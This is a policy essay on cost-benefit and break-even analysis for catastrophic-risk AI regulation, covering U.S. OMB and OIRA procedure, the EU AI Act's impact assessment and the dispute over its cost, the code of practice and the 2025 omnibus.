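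A break-even analysis avoids the infinite sum because the agency chooses a single loss, but that choice then determines the result, as the tail did in the sum. If the disaster would kill every American, the $1 billion version of the reporting rule breaks even if it reduces the probability of the disaster by only 1 in 4.3 million. The judge Richard Posner put the cost of human extinction at a minimum of $600 trillion, and at that figure the required reduction is 1 in 600,000. When the required reduction is this small, almost any rule passes, and the calculation no longer helps anyone tell a good rule from a bad one.

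Posner's own example was the particle accelerator, which some scientists had suggested might, with a minute probability, create a form of matter that would crush the Earth into a dense sphere. If an analysis assigns extinction a high enough cost, that suggestion alone could justify a ban. Phillips-Robins replies that officials should trust an estimate less as the claimed benefit grows. A claim that a policy will save ten lives may be sound, but a claim that it will save billions usually means the evaluation has gone wrong. He wants agencies to support any such result with a plausible explanation in words.

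Publishing the result for several sizes of loss would also help, as would counting large losses the rule itself might cause. If a strict AI rule delayed a medicine that would have saved 10,000 people, the delay would cost $130 billion at $13 million a life. To offset that cost, the rule would have to lower the probability of a disaster that kills a million people by one percentage point.

### When nobody can give a probability

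Some critics think the question has no answer. John Maynard Keynes wrote in 1937 that for certain events, such as a European war or the obsolescence of a new invention, there is no basis for calculating a probability. The economists John Kay and Mervyn King apply this to pandemics, nuclear annihilation and "our subjection to robots". Officials who accept this view can't say whether a rule lowers the risk by more or less than 1 in 13,000.

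The usual alternative is the precautionary principle, under which governments should act against serious and irreversible harm before scientists are certain of it. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that this is a general principle of international law and that, together with the right to life, it obliges states to regulate AI because of the risk of extinction. They concede that scientists have not agreed on how likely extinction is, and that most experts who warn of it don't claim it is probable.

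Sunstein is a well-known critic of the precautionary principle. Because regulation also carries risks, a rule against taking risks can forbid every option, including doing nothing. AI might design cures for terrible diseases or destroy humanity, and officials can't use the principle to decide whether building it or banning it is the cautious choice. But in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* he defends a limited form of precaution. When officials face a possible catastrophe and can't assign probabilities to the outcomes, it can be reasonable to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, a strategy called maximin. He adds that they should consider the precaution's costs and whether it creates dangers of its own.

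Phillips-Robins rejects maximin even in that form. He gives the example of a heart drug that would probably save thousands of lives but has a 0.001% chance of a serious hidden defect that would harm millions. Maximin would keep it off the market. In other cases maximin gives no answer. No available policy rules out a terrible pandemic, for example, so the worst outcome is the same whichever policy officials choose. The reporting rule has this problem too, because the disaster could still happen even if companies filed every report on time.

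His main argument applies the reasoning behind the transparency defence to probabilities instead of prices. Someone who says nobody can estimate the chance of an attack on the New York subway tomorrow, and then takes the subway to work, acts as if the chance is very small. In the same way, an agency that drops a $1 billion rule because it might not prevent a $13 trillion disaster acts as if the rule would cut the yearly risk by less than 1 in 13,000.

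An official can act on an implied probability without having good grounds for it. The philosopher Jon Elster observed that one could get a political scientist to give a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but nobody would act on the answer. Phillips-Robins replies that officials should respond to bad estimates by making better ones, since rules of thumb such as maximin are subject to the same human biases. That reply is fair when better evidence is available, as it is for pandemics, but such evidence may take years to arrive for AI.

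Carpenter and colleagues think AI presents a deeper difficulty, because people have to be able to describe an event before they can assign it a probability. A regulator who worries that a new drug damages the liver knows what liver damage looks like and what it costs, and needs only to find out how often the drug causes it. Nobody has a comparable list of what a powerful AI system might do. In one exercise, researchers at the policy research organisation RAND played terrorists planning a biological attack, and a language model gave them little extra help. The exercise could not show whether people would find other ways to do great harm with such a model.

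Carpenter and colleagues propose to build the list by having one group write detailed scenarios like the bomb in Atlanta and a separate group of insurance underwriters give each one a probability and a cost. Officials would then combine the results. The groups would repeat this regularly, so that over time they imagined more of the possible disasters. Keeping the groups apart should stop the people who invent a frightening story from also deciding how likely it is. The paper supports the idea with a mathematical model rather than a trial, so it remains to be seen whether underwriters would agree with each other about AI, though any disagreement would also be worth publishing.

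### The claim that ordinary analysis already supports more spending

Shulman and Thornley argue that cost-benefit analysis justifies spending a great deal on reducing catastrophic risks, even though the probabilities are unknown. They want to show this without relying on longtermism, the view that protecting humanity's long-term future deserves very high priority, because most voters would refuse the sacrifices that a strong version of that view would require.

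They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people. Ord's estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war combine to give a 17% chance of one over the next century, or about 1.85% per decade. Shulman and Thornley then list measures such as better protective equipment, early detection of new pathogens, arms control and research on AI safety. They put the cost at less than $400 billion over ten years and expect these measures to lower the chance of a catastrophe in the decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. The rest is multiplication:

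1. With fewer than 9 billion people in the world, each American has at least a 5-in-9 chance of dying in such a catastrophe. Lowering its probability by 0.1 points lowers each American's risk of death by 0.055 points.
2. Across 330 million people, that saves 181,500 American lives in expectation.
3. At $7 million each, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
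4. If the whole benefit comes after ten years, discounting at 7% leaves $646 billion, which is more than the cost.

About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans who were already alive in 2025. Their share is worth roughly $517 billion, so the measures would pass a cost-benefit test even if it gave no weight to future generations. With inputs the authors consider more realistic, the benefits are over 20 times the costs.

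They were cautious about the price of a life, the discount rate and the timing. But the conclusion depends most on the 0.1 points, which they didn't derive. They ask the reader to imagine a large set of worlds that fit the available evidence, and claim that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. This explains what the number means but gives little reason to believe it, and they admit that a full defence would need more space.

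A break-even calculation shows how much room for error the argument has. The measures cover their cost if they lower the chance of a catastrophe over the decade by 0.062 percentage points, or about 1 in 1,600. On Ord's figures, that is roughly 3% of the total risk, which seems a modest reduction to expect for $400 billion. A sceptic who thinks the risk is a hundred times smaller would have to reject the package, because even removing the risk entirely would not cover the cost.

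Little of the money is for AI. The paper allows up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance, nearly all of it for research, and this spending would pay for itself if it reduced the risk by about 1 in 65,000 over the decade. A binding rule would also impose costs on companies and their customers, so the result can't simply be applied to a regulation like the one BIS proposed.

### Proposals to put catastrophic risk in Circular A-4

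In 2022, Phillips-Robins could find no public cost-benefit analysis in which a regulator tried to value protection from a hostile or misaligned AI system. He proposed an amendment to Circular A-4 under which agencies would apply ordinary quantitative analysis to catastrophic risks, pay attention to fat tails and add a full written explanation. It would also cover rules that affect such a risk by accident. An agency that loosened a rule to save companies money would have to consider whether the change made a disaster more likely.

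He also drafted an executive order that would require each relevant agency to report every year on the catastrophic risks in its field, including experts' estimates of their likelihood. These reports would provide published probabilities for AI catastrophes even in years when no agency proposed a rule.

A footnote in OMB's 2023 draft encouraged analysts to consider whether a rule involving a catastrophic risk might impose costs on future generations. Winter, Van Ardsale and Frazier (2023) welcomed the footnote in *LawAI's thoughts on proposed updates to U.S. federal benefit-cost analysis*. They also wanted a minimum period that every analysis must cover and a clear statement that even very unlikely catastrophes count among a rule's important effects. Finally, they wanted agencies to treat future generations as a separate group when reporting who gains and who loses.

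The most radical suggestion from Winter and colleagues was a discount rate of zero for irreversible harm. They argue that the usual reason for discounting doesn't apply to such harm. People discount future money partly because they could invest it today and have more later, but nobody can invest an extinct species or a dead population. Sunstein and the law professor Arden Rowell have pointed out a danger in zero rates. If a life saved in 50 years counts as much as one saved now, and money grows in the meantime, a government can always justify investing its safety budget and waiting. This objection is weaker for a disaster that might happen before the investment pays off.

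The final text of November 2023 met the institute's requests only in part. OMB declined to limit how far ahead agencies could look, although a group of state attorneys general wanted it to restrict predictions about effects centuries away. It also set no minimum number of years, but said agencies should look far enough ahead that a longer analysis would not turn a net benefit into a net cost or change which option came out best. It set the default discount rate at 2%, not the zero the institute wanted. The return to the 2003 circular in 2025 reversed these changes.

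Winter and colleagues also asked OIRA to require a full analysis of any rule that might raise or lower a catastrophic risk, whatever the rule's cost. That would have covered the reporting rule. They relied on the test in Executive Order 12866 for material harm to public health or safety. Since that test doesn't cover harm that a rule prevents, a president would probably have to amend the order.

### What an agency would have to write down

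The EPA took a different approach to uncertain benefits in January 2026, when it announced in a rule on gas turbine emissions that it would stop putting dollar values on the health benefits of its air rules while it considered other techniques. It said the old figures had conveyed more certainty than the evidence supported, according to Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026). The agency would still estimate how much pollution a rule prevents. The change need not alter the standards themselves, since under the Clean Air Act they are not based on comparing costs with benefits.

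An agency could say the same about AI with more justification, since its estimates would be far weaker than the EPA's. But break-even analysis is meant for uncertain benefits. The EPA could divide the cost of an air rule by the value it assigns to a statistical life and publish how many deaths the rule would have to prevent to justify its cost. Readers could then compare that number with the medical evidence, even if the evidence was imprecise.

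For the reporting rule, BIS would have needed to publish the cost of the reports and of any delay they caused, the disaster it was trying to prevent and when it might happen, and the value it placed on preventing the deaths. A company could then argue that the lost innovation was $10 billion rather than $1 billion, which raises the reduction in the disaster's probability needed to justify the rule to about 1 in 1,300. A biologist could dispute the estimate of a million deaths.

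None of them could calculate whether the reports would lower the yearly risk by 1 in 13,000. BIS would have had to argue for that in words, by explaining which test results would worry it, what it would then do, and why a company would not have done the same unprompted. Reasonable people could still disagree, but an official who adopted or dropped the rule would at least have put their name to a claim about whether it reduces the risk by that much.

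## What the EU assessed, and did not assess, for the AI Act

In April 2021 the European Commission published a full impact assessment with its bill for the AI Act, which let outsiders check far more than they could in any of the American proposals. The assessment covered the Commission's original bill. The Parliament and the Council later added duties for the most capable AI models, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed to postpone or relax other parts of the law. Neither set of changes seems to have had a full assessment.

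### The options in the 2021 assessment

The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021) compares five ways to regulate AI with a baseline in which the EU does nothing. Its totals are estimated maximums for 2025.

| Option | Cost of meeting the requirements | Cost of outside checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A voluntary label for trustworthy AI | €0 to €3 billion, all voluntary | None |
| 2. Separate rules for particular uses as problems arise | Not estimated | Not estimated |
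| 3. Binding duties for high-risk systems in every sector | €100 million to €500 million | About €100 million |
| 3+. Option 3, plus voluntary codes of conduct for other systems | As option 3, plus voluntary costs that could bring the total to €3 billion | Slightly above €100 million |
| 4. Binding duties for all AI systems | About €3 billion | €1 billion to €3 billion |

The Commission chose option 3+. It scored the options from "0" (no better than the baseline) to "+++" (much better) on how well they met its aims, on efficiency, on consistency with other policies and on proportionality. Option 4 did best at protecting people because it covered every system, but the Commission thought it would burden many applications that posed little risk. The plus signs don't show how much extra protection option 4 would have provided, or how much would have justified its higher cost.

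The cost of option 3 depends mostly on which uses count as high-risk. The Commission wrote that it could not give a precise estimate because the legislator had not yet decided the list of high-risk uses. But the bill it published on the same day contained a proposed list, including sorting job applications, marking exams and scoring borrowers. Analysts could have estimated the cost of that list, and of a longer and a shorter one. Instead the Commission assumed that the duties would apply to 5% to 15% of AI systems, reasoning that high-risk uses were exceptional.

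### The cost of a high-risk system

The cost figures come from research the Commission paid for. Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021), in *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, listed the tasks each requirement would create, estimated the hours, and multiplied them by an hourly wage. They assumed that an average AI system costs €170,000 to develop.

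| Requirement | Cost per system | How the Commission treated it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | €2,763 | Counted |
| Documentation | €4,390 | Counted |
| Information for users | €3,627 | Counted |
| Human oversight | €7,764 | Treated as the user's cost and left out of the total |
| Robustness and accuracy | €10,733 | Zero for firms that follow normal practice |
| All five | €29,277 | |

The three items the Commission counted add up to €10,780. It cut this by about a third, because firms would do some of the work without a law and would get faster at the rest. That left €6,000 to €7,000 per system, which the Commission called 4% to 5% of the development cost, though it is closer to 3.5% to 4%. Applying 4% to 5% to €65 billion, a high forecast of AI investment in 2025, gives about €3 billion if the duties covered every system. The Commission took 5% to 15% of that to get €100 million to €500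 million.

Because readers can follow each of these steps, they can see what the total leaves out, most clearly the cost of human oversight. The Commission estimated that oversight would cost a user €5,000 to €8,000 a year where it was needed, or about a tenth of one employee's time. A supplier pays its €6,000 to €7,000 once, but every customer might pay for oversight every year. If 100 employers used the same recruitment software, together they could spend €500,000 to €800,000 a year. The Commission notes under its table of totals that this cost is excluded, but gives no EU-wide estimate of it there.

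A less visible gap is the cost of a quality management system, which is a set of documented procedures for designing, testing and correcting a product. Renda and colleagues estimated that a firm starting from nothing would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and €71,400 a year to maintain it. The Commission left out this cost, arguing that makers of products already subject to outside checks have such systems, and that sellers of facial recognition for public places must have them too, since no customer would risk buying from a seller without one. But elsewhere in the assessment the Commission says that all providers of high-risk AI will have to set up quality management, and it gives no reason to think that a small company selling recruitment software already has such a system.

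Renda and colleagues put the cost to the EU in 2025 at about €1.45 billion, while the Commission's figures add up to €600 million at most. Renda and colleagues included all five requirements, after subtracting about 36% for work that firms would do anyway. They also assumed that every high-risk system would go through an outside examination, at an average of €16,800 to €23,000 each. The Commission expected most suppliers to check their own systems and allowed €3,000 to €7,500 for an outside review of the paperwork where the law required one. These choices are defensible, but the Commission never mentions the study's higher total in its chapter on costs, even though it says there that its estimates come from the study. Neither total includes the cost of outside lawyers and consultants.

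### How the Commission treated the benefits

The benefits table in the draft assessment contains no numbers. The Commission described the reduction in risks to safety and fundamental rights as "not quantifiable", meaning impossible to calculate. It called greater trust, legal certainty and wider use of AI "not directly quantifiable", meaning they could be calculated with much more data or many assumptions. The second label is harder to defend on transparency grounds, because if officials believed that more trust would lead more firms to buy AI, they could have published a rough figure and the assumptions behind it.

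A footnote cites a study by the Parliament's research service, which suggested that common EU rules on AI ethics could add €294.9 billion to GDP and create 4.6 million jobs by 2030. That figure measures the gain from having one set of rules instead of different national ones. The Commission's cost estimate assumes that member states would pass no AI laws of their own, even though the Commission thought they probably would. Subtracting the costs from the €294.9 billion would therefore compare the Act with two different futures. If the Commission's forecast is right, its cost estimate is too high, because firms would have spent similar amounts or more complying with national laws.

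In the assessment, the European Commission was more candid about values than about quantities. It gave the example of recruitment software that is profitable only if its supplier doesn't have to stop it discriminating against women. In such cases, the Commission wrote, the Act implies that the right to equal treatment matters more than the lost business. The Commission stated this moral choice in words, as critics of cost-benefit analysis such as Sinden ask officials to do, so readers who disagree can see which judgment to dispute.

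A break-even calculation would have let readers judge whether fairer treatment is worth the cost of the rules, without putting a price on discrimination. If an employer uses a system to screen 10,000 applicants in a year, then at the top of the Commission's ranges the supplier pays €7,000 and the employer pays €8,000 for oversight. Together, that is €1.50 per applicant.

### The Regulatory Scrutiny Board's two opinions

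The Regulatory Scrutiny Board (2021), the Commission's internal reviewer, discussed the first draft of the impact assessment on 16 December 2020 and gave a negative opinion for three main reasons. The draft was unclear about how the bill would fit with planned rules on liability for AI. It described the legal form of each option but not its precise content. It also did not show how large the costs would be for the systems the bill would regulate, or whether fixed costs would keep small firms out of the market.

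The Board also wanted to know why the bill banned four particular practices, why each use belonged on the high-risk list, and what the alternatives were. It thought policymakers needed to understand these choices before deciding. These were also the choices that affected companies and citizens most.

The department sent a new draft in February 2021, and the Board gave it a positive opinion, noting significant improvements. Its remaining criticism was that the draft did not "clearly justify the presented cost levels" or give their sources, so the Board still could not judge whether the costs would shut out small firms. It told the department to explain its method and to discuss in detail where and why its figures differed from the supporting study.

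The published assessment names the study and explains why it treats oversight and robustness separately, which answers part of the criticism. Its cost estimates still treat the high-risk list as a single unknown share of the market and don't compare the costs of different lists. The Board could not insist on changes, because its positive opinion allowed the department to go ahead. Its work did help outsiders, because the Commission published both opinions with the bill, and anyone who read them could see that the cost figures were the weak point.

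### The dispute over €31 billion

The Center for Data Innovation, part of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF) in Washington, challenged those figures three months later. Mueller's *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years* estimates that the Act would cost businesses €10.9 billion a year by 2025 and reduce AI investment by almost 20%. The Act would cost a small firm with a turnover of €10 million up to €400,000 for one high-risk product, about 40% of its profits. ITIF's *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe* (2021) adds that the estimate excludes harder-to-measure losses, such as entrepreneurs leaving for countries with lighter rules.

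The Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels research institute whose staff had led the supporting study, replied in September with *Clarifying the costs for the EU’s AI Act* (2021). CEPS accused the Center of misleadingly recombining the study's numbers. It traced the 17% behind the Center's estimate to the study, where the five requirements together cost €29,277 on a €170,000 system. CEPS suspected that Mueller had multiplied this percentage by all AI investment in the EU from 2021 to 2025.

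The published tables support that suspicion. The higher of the Commission's two investment forecasts adds up to €182 billion over the five years, and 17% of that is €31 billion. The tables also show how much each disputed assumption matters. The figures below are for 2025 and leave out the cost of outside checks.

| Calculation | Cost in 2025 |
|---|---|
| 17% of all AI investment in the EU | €11.4 billion |
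| Count only the 10% of systems that the study assumed to be high-risk | €1.1 billion |
| Subtract 36% for work that firms would do anyway and for learning | €730 million |
| Leave out oversight and robustness, as the Commission did | €270 million |

Most of the gap comes from the share of systems covered. The Center's total makes sense only if every AI system in Europe is high-risk, but Mueller himself put about 35% of the economy's non-financial sectors in that category. Using 35% would have cut his five-year total to about €11 billion. CEPS also objected to the 35% figure, because the bill covered particular uses, not whole sectors. In education, for example, it covered software that assesses students or decides who gets a place, but not software that plans timetables.

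CEPS had the stronger argument in principle about practices that firms already follow. An analyst should not count accuracy tests that a company runs to sell a working product as a cost of the law. But how much firms already do is a factual question, and the 36% was the researchers' own estimate, which they had checked with industry in workshops.

The Center had a stronger case on quality management. CEPS pointed out that the Center's €400,000 figure was probably the study's highest set-up cost plus a year's maintenance, and that only firms without a quality management system would pay it. ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021) quotes Commission staff as saying that including the cost would have been "misleading", because most companies making AI already have such systems.

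The Commission's total may be too low even if most firms already have quality management in place. If 10% of the €66 billion forecast for 2025 goes to high-risk systems that cost €170,000 each, firms will build about 39,000 of them. If each comes from a different firm, and one firm in ten has to set up quality management from scratch, those 3,900 firms would spend between €1 billion and €1.6 billion in the first year. That is well above the Commission's total for all the duties it counted. Firms with several products would spread the cost across them, and it would fall after the first year. The Commission's total still depends on an assumption about how many firms already have quality management, for which it offered little evidence.

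The exchange shows how publication is meant to work. An opponent of the bill criticized the official estimate, and other researchers used the same tables to find his mistake. CEPS also conceded that people could reasonably challenge its 10% assumption. But its correction came about two months after the report, when the $36 billion cost had already appeared in headlines.

*What costs should we expect from the EU’s AI Act?*, an analysis of the cost to individual organisations, criticises both the Commission's figures and the Center's. Mueller also attacked the promised benefits, calling them "opinions and shibboleths", but he had no numbers for them and so could not analyse them as he had tried to analyse the costs.

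Both sides accepted that coverage was the central question. Mueller said the debate depended on what fraction of systems would count as high-risk. Barczentewicz and Mueller (2021) then argued in *More Than Meets The AI* that the bill defined AI so broadly that it would regulate a wide range of ordinary software.

Later evidence has not settled what share of AI systems is high-risk. In 2023 the appliedAI Institute, a German research organisation, classified 106 AI systems that companies were using. It rated 18% as high-risk and 42% as not high-risk, and could not tell for the other 40%. On the Commission's method, the annual cost would be about €540 million if 18% of systems were high-risk, and €1.7 billion if the unclear ones were too, bringing the share to 58%. In May 2026, five years after estimating that 5% to 15% of systems would be high-risk, the Commission issued draft guidelines on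 which systems count as high-risk. The guidelines contain over 130 pages of examples, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026).

### The duties that Parliament and the Council added

The 2021 assessment was about systems that firms build for a particular use. Its executive summary, the European Commission's *Impact assessment on a Regulatory Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, groups the new risks into those to safety and security and those to fundamental rights. The bill had no duties for general-purpose models, which can write text, answer questions and produce code for thousands of uses their developers don't choose.

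The Council, which represents the member states' governments, addressed general-purpose AI first. In December 2022, days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, it agreed a version of the bill that left the Commission to decide later how the high-risk requirements should apply to such AI. Before deciding, the Commission would have had to consult the public and carry out a detailed impact assessment. In June 2023 the Parliament voted instead to put duties for "foundation models" directly into the law.

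Negotiators from the Council and the Parliament settled the final version in December 2023, after three days of talks. All developers of general-purpose models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of models with systemic risk must also test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The threshold of 10^25 operations, above which the law presumes systemic risk, had appeared in neither the Council's text nor the Parliament's. The final version dropped the impact assessment that the Council had wanted, since the law now set the duties itself.

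No institution seems to have published an assessment of what these duties would cost or achieve. The 2016 agreement on better law-making did not require one, since it lets the Parliament and the Council each decide whether to carry out an assessment and which of their own amendments are substantial. It also lets either of them ask the Commission to extend its original assessment.

The Parliament has the staff to assess the impact of legislation. In September 2024, its research service published an additional impact assessment of a separate bill on AI liability at a committee's request. The Parliament had six months between its vote on the AI Act and the final deal in which to assess the duties for general-purpose AI.

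The 2021 figures could not fill the gap, because they were based on an assumed average development cost of €170,000, whereas Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said that training GPT-4 cost more than $100 million. The duties are also different. Nobody had estimated the cost of testing whether a model helps people make biological weapons, or how much such tests reduce the danger.

An assessment would also have had to compare alternatives, some of which politicians were already debating. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy circulated a paper that opposed binding rules for the models themselves. They preferred codes of conduct for models, with the law's requirements applying to the uses of AI. Officials could have compared that plan with the Parliament's, and the threshold of 10^25 operations with the 10^26 that President Biden had chosen six weeks before the deal.

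After the negotiations, the Commission briefly explained that the threshold of 10^25 operations captured the most advanced models of the time, GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini, and that nobody yet understood the abilities of models above that level well enough. The explanation did not include a forecast of how many models would later cross the threshold. By mid-2025 the research organisation Epoch AI had counted more than 30. The Commission can raise the threshold, so this growth doesn't prove that the number was wrong. But if a forecast had been published, critics could have asked in 2023 whether the law should cover two models or 30.

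Lawmakers had a reasonable excuse for not assessing the duties before passing them. The technology had changed a great deal since the bill was drafted, and a new assessment might have taken a year. If dangerous models were coming soon, a rough rule in 2024 could be better than a carefully studied one in 2026. That argument would justify passing the duties first and assessing them soon afterwards, but the institutions do not appear to have made that later assessment either.

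### The code of practice

The Act describes the duties for general-purpose models in a few paragraphs and leaves the detail to a code of practice. Independent experts wrote the code for the Commission's AI Office and published three drafts, each open to comment from about 1,000 participants. The final version came out on 10 July 2025, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter lists four dangers for developers to examine in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control over a model.

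The code does not seem to have had an impact assessment. It is formally voluntary, and people outside the Commission wrote it, so it did not fit the usual procedure. Developers still have good reasons to sign it. The Commission has promised signatories a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty, and companies that refuse must show in some other way that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and several others signed. Meta refused, and xAI accepted only the safety chapter.

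Public drafting let people criticize the proposed measures before they were final, an opportunity the negotiators of December 2023 had not offered. A participant could object that a particular test was useless or too expensive. But the drafters did not have to estimate what the tests would cost or how much they would reduce the chance of a disaster, so participants debated the wording of the duties without any official estimate of their effects.

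### The AI omnibus

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed to amend the Act through an "omnibus", a bill that changes several rules at once to simplify them. The main change was to delay the duties for the listed high-risk uses from August 2026 until the Commission had confirmed that technical standards were ready, or until December 2027 at the latest. The bill would also have freed companies from having to teach their staff about AI, and from having to register systems whose uses were on the list but which they had judged not to be high-risk.

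The Commission published a staff working document with the proposal but no full impact assessment, and the Regulatory Scrutiny Board gave no opinion. The Commission claimed that its digital package would save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. That figure also covers changes to EU rules on data, privacy and cybersecurity, so it is weak evidence about the AI Act. It is also not a net benefit, because it does not subtract any harm that the lighter rules might allow.

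The delay alone would save suppliers up to roughly €800 million, based on 16 months without the duties at the Commission's highest total in the 2021 assessment, about €600 million a year. The assessment has no matching figure for the people the duties were meant to protect, because the Commission had called those benefits impossible to calculate, and a rule is easier to postpone when its benefits have not been estimated.

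The Commission defended not doing an impact assessment by arguing that the amendments were targeted and technical, and that there were no real alternatives to compare. It had an assessment of the original Act, had asked for public comments in September and October 2025, and believed that its staff document covered the costs and savings. It also had a reason to hurry, because the standards bodies were late and companies would otherwise have had to comply by August 2026 without knowing what compliance required.

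The lateness of the standards is a strong argument for some delay, but it doesn't show that the Commission had no alternatives to compare. It could have proposed a shorter delay, postponed only the duties that needed standards, or set fixed dates, as the Parliament and the Council later did. Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) records the agreement in principle of 7 May 2026 to defer the deadlines. The amendment entered into force on 27 July, according to The National Law Review, and moved the duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. It also banned AI systems that create intimate images of people without their consent, a ban the Commission had not proposed in November.

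Other bodies commented on the bill while lawmakers were considering it. The European Central Bank (2026), for instance, stressed the need to protect health, safety and fundamental rights in a formal opinion in March. But there was no estimate of the harm the delay would do, so anyone who wanted to argue that it would do more harm than good had to produce one.

The Commission still writes full assessments for its digital laws. The Cloud and AI Development Act, a bill to expand Europe's computing capacity, went through the normal procedure, and the Regulatory Scrutiny Board (2026) approved its assessment on the third attempt in May 2026.

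The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints against EU institutions, criticised similar shortcuts eight days after the Commission proposed the AI omnibus. Her inquiry covered three earlier proposals, on companies' sustainability duties, farm subsidies and migrant smuggling. The Commission had skipped their impact assessments, arguing that the proposals were urgent. She found maladministration because the Commission had not properly justified the urgency or kept adequate records of its reasons. In the sustainability case, the Commission's other departments had about a day, over a weekend, to examine the draft.

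The Commission had replied that its rules allow exceptions and that it had to respond quickly to economic and political pressure. Anjinho accepted that it must sometimes act fast, but she wanted it to apply its rules on exceptions consistently and explain publicly why a case qualified. She did not examine the AI omnibus. The Commission had consulted more widely on that bill than on the sustainability one, and had relied mainly on the claim that the changes were technical. Her recommendations are not binding, so the Commission can keep using the exception if it is willing to accept the criticism.

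## Who contests a published analysis, and by what means

The transparency defence works only if outsiders can challenge a published assumption and actually do. In the dispute over the cost of the EU's AI Act, rival think tanks did this through reports and headlines. American critics can also challenge an analysis formally, by commenting on the proposed rule, meeting the White House officials who review it, asking the agency to correct its information, or suing.

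### Comments and meetings

Commenting on a proposed rule costs little. Agencies take comments seriously partly because they may later have to defend the rule in court. Graham and Noe note that in 2024 the Supreme Court suspended an EPA plan on air pollution because the agency had not responded reasonably to comments. Judges also usually refuse to hear an objection that nobody raised with the agency, so a company that expects to sue files its economist's report as a comment. Critics also commented on BIS's proposed 2024 reporting rule, but BIS apparently never had to answer them because it did not adopt the rule.

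Outsiders can also ask to meet OIRA while it reviews a draft. OIRA's *Guidance Implementing Section 2(e) of Executive Order 14094 (Modernizing Regulatory Review)* (2023) describes these meetings as listening sessions, in which officials may ask questions but won't discuss their own thinking. OIRA publishes the date, the subject, the attendees and any documents they hand over. Most rules attract fewer than five requests. A point raised only at such a meeting doesn't count as a comment, so the agency doesn't have to answer it.

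The timing makes it hard to contest an analysis in a meeting with OIRA. OIRA reviews a proposed rule before the agency publishes it, so visitors at that stage usually haven't seen the figures. When OIRA reviews the final rule, visitors have seen only the analysis published with the proposal, not the revised one.

President Biden had ordered OIRA to make the meetings easier for newcomers. Public Citizen, a consumer group, supported the reform as a way to bring different perspectives into the process. OIRA simplified its request form, made a video in English and Spanish, and promised that if it had too many requests, it would give priority to people who had not attended a meeting in the past three years. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, but OIRA's *How To Guide for E.O. 12866 Meetings*, still online in June 2026, invites any member of the public to ask for a meeting.

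Anyone who wants a meeting with OIRA must request it before the review ends, which for some repeals now means within 14 days. The October 2025 memorandum that set this deadline also reduces consultation with stakeholders, according to Morgan Lewis' *Speeding Up Deregulation*. A trade association that checks OIRA's list of rules under review every day can still get a meeting in that time, but a small charity may not hear about the repeal until the review is over.

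### Requests for correction

The Information Quality Act, which Congress attached to a spending law in 2000, lets people ask an agency to correct information it has published. Under OMB's guidelines, an agency that refuses must offer an appeal.

The Act adds little for someone who wants to contest a proposed rule. Agencies generally treat a correction request about a proposal as a comment and answer it with the others. If the agency refuses to make the correction, the critic probably can't sue. In *Salt Institute v. Leavitt* (2006), salt producers wanted the data behind government advice on sodium and blood pressure, and a federal appeals court held that the Act gives nobody a legal right to correct information. The procedure is more useful for contesting claims outside rulemaking, such as those in a government report on AI risk that no agency has yet used to support a rule.

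### Lawsuits

Executive Order 12866 gives nobody a right to sue, so challengers rely mainly on the Administrative Procedure Act, which requires courts to set aside arbitrary rules. When an agency defends a rule with an economic analysis, judges examine that analysis as part of the agency's reasoning.

*Business Roundtable v. SEC* (2011) shows how closely courts may examine an agency's analysis. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, had required companies to include board candidates nominated by some shareholders in the voting materials they send out. Two business groups sued, and the appeals court struck down the rule, partly because the SEC had assumed that shareholders would use the rule often when estimating its benefits but rarely when estimating its costs. The judges also faulted the SEC for failing to quantify some costs or explain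 why it couldn't. The SEC was particularly vulnerable to this challenge because its own statutes require it to consider a rule's effects on efficiency, competition and investment.

Groups that want stricter rules can use the same kind of argument. In *Center for Biological Diversity v. NHTSA* (2008), environmental groups and several states challenged fuel economy standards for light trucks. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) had given no dollar value to the reduction in carbon emissions, arguing that estimates varied too widely. The court replied that the value was "certainly not zero" and ordered the agency to reconsider. NHTSA had put dollar values on other uncertain effects, which made the omission harder to defend.

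An agency that left the benefits of an AI safety rule out of its totals could face the same objection. The challengers in the NHTSA case, however, could point to published estimates of the damage from carbon emissions. No comparable range of estimates exists for an AI catastrophe, so a court might accept a break-even calculation or an explanation in words.

Businesses bring many of these cases. The US Chamber of Commerce, for example, sued over a Federal Trade Commission rule that, according to Graham and Noe, tripled the cost of notifying the government about mergers. A federal court in Texas struck down the rule in 2026, finding that the commission had not adequately shown that the rule's benefits bore a reasonable relationship to its costs.

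The law on who may sue makes such cases easier for companies to bring. A challenger must show a concrete injury, which is easy for a company that has to pay for compliance. It is harder for a person who fears that a weak rule raises the chance of a disaster. In 2006 an appeals court let an environmental group sue over a rule on a pesticide that thins the ozone layer, because experts had estimated that the rule raised each person's lifetime risk of skin cancer by about 1 in 200,000. Opponents of a weak AI rule would have to persuade a court to accept an estimate that most experts consider speculative.

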